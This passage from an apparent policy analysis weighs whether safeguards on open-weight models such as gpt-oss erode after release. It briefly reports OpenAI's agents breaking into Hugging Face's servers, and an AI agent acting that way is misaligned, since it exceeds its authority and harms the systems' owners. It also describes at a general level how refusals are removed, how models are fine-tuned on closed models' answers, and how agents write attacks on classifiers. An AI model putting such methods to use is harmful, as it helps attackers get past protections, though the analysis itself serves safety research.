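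The model card is more cautious than the paper's title, describing the hacking results as probable lower bounds because better tools or methods could raise performance substantially. OpenAI's general rules also call any one-time test of a model's abilities "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch. The post objects that such tests are meant to establish an upper limit. This objection matters more for open weights, because the developer cannot add safeguards later if the first estimate proves too low.

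### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed an early draft of its study to METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. OpenAI added training data on protocol errors and created TroubleshootingBench partly in response.

Neither METR nor OpenAI has publicly described a recommendation to examine how the results might change as attack methods improve. The closest item in the model card is a note that OpenAI had flagged estimates of future attack costs for follow-up. METR has described only the six most urgent of its 17 recommendations, so a reviewer may have raised the question elsewhere.

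The terms of METR's review made it unlikely to address future attacks. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain, and it did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the one in the study. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result, which would give everyone else the benefit of its money and expertise. The same thing could happen by accident years after a release.

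A reviewer suggested that OpenAI score open and closed models together, with the closed model answering whatever it was willing to answer and the open model answering the rest. This would have partly tested the effect of later systems, but OpenAI declined. It replied that closed models already answered nearly all of its harmless test questions, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is a fair point about those questions, but an attacker who combines models this way gains whenever a better closed model appears, even if the open weights never change.

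METR also could not find out what score would have stopped the release. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for High in biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

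### What a margin for future attacks would look like

Engineers who build a bridge allow for loads heavier than any they have measured. A developer could do something similar by asking whether a model would stay below the danger threshold if attacks kept improving for as long as people had reason to use the weights. In simplified form, the developer would publish only if

E + g · t < H

where E is the score that the best available attack reaches before release, H is the score at which the model would count as too dangerous, g is the expected gain per year from better methods and teachers, and t is the number of years for which the old weights would still be useful to an attacker. As an invented example, suppose that E is 50 and H is 60. If attacks add four points a year, the margin lasts two and a half years. If they add ten, it lasts one.

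Outsiders cannot do this calculation for gpt-oss because OpenAI has not published H. A developer that knows H would still have to estimate g and t.

A developer could estimate g by fine-tuning its model on answers from several generations of teachers, from the oldest available to the newest, and measuring how quickly the result rises. It should then measure E using the best teacher, even if a competitor made it. The trend would be rough, and gains may level off as a small model reaches the limit of what it can learn. The developer could check the forecast by attacking an open model published two years earlier, first with the methods of that time and then with current ones.

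The value of t depends on how soon a more capable open model makes the old one pointless to attack, which is disputed. A developer that expects this within months needs only a small margin.

OpenAI could check whether its forecast was right by rerunning its 2025 study after release, using teacher models that have appeared since o3 and agents that do the fine-tuning themselves. The study is well suited to this because it already has a fixed model, a set of tests and published comparisons. Developers could justify smaller safety margins for similar models if the scores had hardly moved, but the next release would need a larger margin if gpt-oss had scored higher than o3.

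A large margin would also delay or prevent the release of some models that would never have become dangerous. People would then lose, or wait longer for, the benefits of open weights, which include private use on one's own computer, independent research and less dependence on a few companies. Davidson and colleagues' buffer, in which protections begin at a lower level of ability, raises the same trade-off, but a company with a closed model can loosen its protections later if they turn out to be unnecessary. It can also publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are public.

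### What other release rules require

Most developers that publish weights have said less in public than OpenAI. According to *Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 survey of the field, Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit it to publish one. Mistral had published only a system for screening what users type, which anyone running the model themselves can switch off. Outsiders cannot tell whether developers that publish no assessment allow for later attacks. Z.AI and Concordia AI are more explicit in the framework they wrote together, where they call for extra uncertainty in estimates of the risk from open weights.

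The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in final form in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code responds to the difficulty of monitoring open models after release by emphasizing safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model. The code's chapter on safety and security also asks developers of the most capable models to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should cover, among other things, improvements in capability after the assessment. It is similar to the allowance missing from the gpt-oss study, but developers choose its size.

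The US government took a different approach in a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the NTIA found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act as capabilities grew. This approach deals with future change by monitoring and responding rather than by leaving a safety margin at release. It can stop the next model from becoming public, but it can do little about a public model that was harmless when the government last checked and has since become dangerous.

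The International AI Safety Report 2026 advises governments and does not set release rules. Its assumption that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards is reasonable for now, but automatic tools and AI agents are changing how much skill this takes. Anyone who relied on the assumption in a release decision would need to recheck it each year.

### Staged release and continued testing

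Staged release means giving access to a few people first and widening it in steps. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can watch for unexpected uses during this period and change the safeguards, or the plan to publish, before the weights are out. Staged release would also help a developer assess later attacks, because newer teachers and agents would appear while the developer still controlled the model. If OpenAI had offered gpt-oss only through its own servers for a year, it could have repeated the malicious fine-tuning with a year of better methods before deciding whether to publish the weights. But users would then have received a model a year behind its competitors, and a company that publishes to win users would be reluctant to wait that long.

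Some technical methods release only part of a model. In split deployment, users run some layers on their own computers and the developer keeps the rest. The two sets of layers must communicate for every word, which makes the model slow. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the hidden layers. Casper and colleagues say that researchers do not know how the difficulty of reconstruction changes with a model's size. Better AI systems might make reconstruction easier. Other proposals tie a model to particular secure chips or let it run only in encrypted form. Current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than any leading open model.

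Toh and Jain want regulators, rather than developers, to decide who gets access. Under their plan, anyone could download models for learning, researchers and businesses would register for more capable ones, and the most capable would never be available for download. If testers removed a model's safeguards, it would get the narrowest access allowed in its tier, or move up a tier until the developer supplied better evidence. Testers can remove refusal training from practically any model, so a strict reading of the rule would penalize nearly every open release. To distinguish between models, the rule would need to set a cost below which removal counts as too easy, and that threshold would have to allow for attacks becoming cheaper.

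Somebody would also have to keep testing after release. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of the original model does not carry over to copies that others have fine-tuned, merged or connected to tools. There are too many copies to test each one. Casper and colleagues suggest tools that infer from the weights which model a copy came from. If a model turned out to be dangerous, researchers could then trace related models and concentrate on the most widely used ones.

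Hosting sites could respond to the results by removing those copies, and biosecurity officials, software maintainers and others who defend against the threat could use them as a warning. Developers could withhold a similar model that they had not yet published. But none of these steps would recover weights that people had already downloaded, so tests after release can replace a safety margin before release only if society has other ways to defend against the danger they find.

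## How the cases compare, and whether old weights matter once newer open models exist

The seven cases differ in which part of the attacker's cost fell and in what made it fall.

| Case | Part of the cost that fell | Size of the change | Did a later AI system cause it? | Safeguard involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retests of tamper-resistant training | Method | Success on harmful requests rose from under 10% to 16–96% | No, people used known attacks | Tamper-resistant training |
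| Models trained on filtered data (*Deep Ignorance*) | None so far; examples are the expensive part | No test with a later system | Unknown | Data filtering |
| Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on Claude's answers | Examples | Gap recovered rose from 39% to 71% with a newer teacher | Yes | None left; others had already removed the refusals |
| Agents that write attack methods (*Claudini*) | Method | Success against a public classifier rose from 47.5% to as much as 80% | Yes, starting from methods people had published | The classifier's training, attacked only through its input |
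| Agents that fine-tune models (PostTrainBench) | Skill | Gap recovered rose from 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 66% with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | None |
| The abliteration tool | Skill | New uncensored originals rose from about 89 to 338 a month | No, it is ordinary software | Refusal training |
| OpenAI's attacks on gpt-oss | None measured | One estimate, made in 2025 | Unknown; a slightly stronger teacher added nothing | Refusal training and light filtering |

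Most of these figures show how much more an attacker gets for a similar effort, and the abliteration row shows how many more altered models people made, so none of them is a price.

Later AI systems caused the change in three cases, but they did not remove a hard-to-remove safeguard from the weights in any of them. No published study appears to have shown a later system doing that.

Even if somebody did show this, it would matter only if an attacker had a reason to use the old weights.

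### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether old weights still matter depends partly on how quickly newer open models replace them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers found the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They then found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than it.

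The lag depends a good deal on what counts as "clearly better". Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled test scores, and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's score has to be higher outright, the lag grows to six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models.

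Other estimates are similar. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the lag at about 4.4 months using METR's data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind. By comparison, *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

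The lag seems to be longer in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.AI. AISI warns against applying its result to other kinds of ability, so these figures are weak evidence about the lag in chemistry or biology.

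All of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, but someone deciding whether to attack old weights would compare them with newer open models, and that gap can also grow quickly. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. That gap of about 11 points is larger than the average gap of 8 between open and closed models in early 2026. When gpt-oss-120b came out, one of Alibaba's open models already had a higher score, though the margins of error overlap.

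### The argument that old weights add little

Old weights add danger only to the extent that an attacker can do more with them than without them. Someone with access to a later system that will answer anything can ask it directly, and would only lose information by teaching an old model first.

People without such a system can download a newer open model, whose refusals are unlikely to stop them. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). He sells protection against such attacks, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, a few more attempts were enough to get it to comply. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American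 counterpart later found that Kimi K3 helped develop software exploits without refusing.

A newer open model may also be cheaper to use than an older closed one. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated that GLM-5.2 would cost $6.12 at its developer's listed price.

The Llama experiment gives this argument some support, although Kaunismaa and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. Claude 4 Opus came out eleven months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet the old open model trained on its answers still had not caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the chemical weapons tasks. Epoch AI put the average lag of open models in that period at three months, so newer open models had probably matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in general ability well before May 2025. An attacker at that point would probably have done better to start from one of those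 models, and could have trained it on Claude 4 Opus's answers too. This is an inference from general scores, since nobody ran the newer models on the same chemical tasks.

### The argument that they still matter

The first reply is that most people have no unguarded later system, because the strongest models are closed and their owners watch for abuse. According to CBS News, Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and reported them. An attacker can avoid being caught by asking a closed system only harmless questions and using an open model for the rest.

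The Llama experiment is good evidence that this combination is more dangerous than either model alone. But that evidence applies to open weights in general, because the newest open model would usually serve an attacker at least as well as an old one. Old weights add risk only where an attacker has a reason to prefer them.

Old weights could still matter if newer open models were better protected. If developers began to filter their training data thoroughly, the last strong models released before then would remain available, and better teacher models would keep expanding what people could do with them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training strategies as a promising way to make open models safer. So far, though, tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 give no sign that leading open models are becoming harder to misuse.

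If this did change, attackers would be drawn to old models that have only refusal training, which took little effort to remove on release day. Later systems would make these models more capable, but would not be needed to break their safeguards. An old model with filtered training data would attract attackers only if every newer open model of similar ability were filtered at least as well.

Hardware is another possible reason old weights might still matter. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 specialised processors. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one graphics processor scores 40 on a general index, 23 points below the top. For a person with one graphics processor, the lag is therefore much longer than four months. But small models are improving too, so an old one would have an advantage only until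 someone released a better one of the same size.

The argument that old weights add little is weakest when the attacker does not choose the model, as when a company filters its messages with an old open model. The attacker's target is the company's copy, so a newer open model is no substitute. The company can end the danger by replacing the model, if it notices in time.

### Safeguards as a way to buy time

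A third view is that safeguards only have to hold until society has prepared for what people can do without them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this preparation "adaptation", meaning steps that reduce the harm from an AI capability once it has spread to a given number of people.

Toner makes the fullest case for buying time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes rules for whichever systems are currently strongest from rules for a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a known virus. The strongest systems become more expensive to build each year, so a government can keep track of them, but a fixed ability rapidly becomes cheaper to reproduce. Trying to stop it from spreading indefinitely therefore requires ever more intrusive control and works less and less well.

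Toner therefore proposes treating the period after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability and before open models acquire it as an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies know what is coming during this period and can prepare. Her examples include helping power grid operators improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She supports delaying open releases to lengthen the buffer and improving forecasts so that preparation can start sooner.

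The time that a safeguard buys for a particular ability ends in one of two ways. Either somebody undoes the safeguard in existing weights, or somebody publishes a new model that has the ability and lacks the safeguard. Counting both from the day when a closed model first shows the ability, the buffer is

B = min(t_undo, t_new)

where t_undo is the time until somebody undoes the safeguard and t_new is the time until the new model appears. Later AI systems shorten the buffer only if they bring t_undo below t_new.

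Refusal training has a t_undo close to zero, as do the tamper-resistant defences that known attacks have broken. The t_undo of thorough data filtering is unknown.

The value of t_new is easier to estimate. If the lags above are a fair guide, it is roughly three to seven months for abilities that only the best closed models have. Even perfect filtering by one developer delays access to the filtered knowledge by no more than that if a competitor publishes an unfiltered model of the same strength. Filtering causes no delay for knowledge that other open models already have.

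Whether a few months are enough depends on the defence. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, and AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as a short window for defenders to prepare. Amodei argues that biology is harder, because a capable model might quickly help to weaponise a virus, while defending against one would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a four-month buffer would mainly help with measures that can start immediately, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The larger projects on Toner's list would have to begin before any model had shown that it could help to weaponise a virus.

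Toner also grants that someone might find techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. For those who hold the buying-time view, this is the main reason to care about old weights. New open models are released publicly, and testers can examine them within days. An attacker who improves an old model in private gives no such warning, so defenders might believe they have months left when they have none.

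Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, go further than Toner. They think restrictions on AI models can gain a few months at most, so governments should focus on making society harder to harm. They also warn that a country relying on restrictions alone would be badly exposed if a single breakthrough made capable models much cheaper to train. A method that restored filtered knowledge cheaply would have a similar effect. But they concede that governments have done little of the work they recommend, which would involve many agencies, companies and local bodies. Under this view, the value of a safeguard depends partly on whether people other than its builders use the time it provides.

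### A worked example with invented costs

The four parts of an attacker's cost help show where a later system makes the most difference. The figures below are invented and describe what an attacker with little expertise might pay to get dangerous answers from two old models, one with only refusal training and one whose training data was also thoroughly filtered.

| Part of the cost | Refusal training, before | Refusal training, after | Filtered data, before | Filtered data, after |
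|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | $50 | $0 | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Method | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Skill | $200 | $50 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Computing | $50 | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| Total | $300 | $100 | $35,100 | $4,600 |

"Before" and "after" refer to the arrival of a later system that can write accurate text on the missing subject and guide the attacker through the training. The filtered model's total falls by $30,500, or 87 percent, and almost nine-tenths of that drop comes from cheaper examples. The total for refusal training falls by only $200, because removing refusals was already cheap. An attacker with $5,000 could always afford to remove the refusals, but can afford to undo the filtering only after the later system arrives.

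The result depends heavily on whether the later system will write the text. If it refuses, and the attacker has to buy the examples at the old price, the filtered model's total falls only 10 percent, to $31,600. Errors in the generated text would also reduce the saving. If the attacker had to pay an expert $10,000 to check it, the total would be $14,600, about three times the figure in the table.

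Even after falling by $30,500, the cost of misusing the filtered model is $4,600, 46 times the cost for the model with refusal training. An attacker who could download a newer open model that knew the subject would only have to remove its refusals, for about $100, and would have no reason to spend $4,600 on the old one. The fall therefore matters in practice only if every open model the attacker could use instead is also filtered.

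As more developers adopt filtering, each filter protects more, but an attacker would also gain more from a later system that could undo one.

### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, AI companies began publicly disputing the merits of open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the dispute began with the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories that it suspected of copying American research through distillation.

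On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories that day, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic absent. The letter had 77 signatories when Anthropic replied three days later, according to PPC Land. It now has more than 200, including OpenAI and Google.

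The signatories argue that open weights let more organisations build on advanced AI, keep prices down, and make customers less dependent on one supplier. They accept that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think a ban would be the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. They defend distillation as an ordinary technique and ask for narrow legal remedies against its unlawful use.

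An incident from the same month supports their point about defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attempted attack. This shows that refusals can hinder defenders, but not that open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

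Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He still considers open models potentially riskier than closed ones. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asks instead for controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

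Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and several other signatories host open models for customers. The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested, including that open weights have benefits and that targeted law should be used against improper distillation. They mainly disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories think it does, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology.

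Neither position addresses safeguards that weaken after release. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which may first appear long after release. Amodei wants tests before release but does not ask for a safety margin against later attacks. His proposed action against distillation targets industrial operations, not someone who needs only a few thousand answers.
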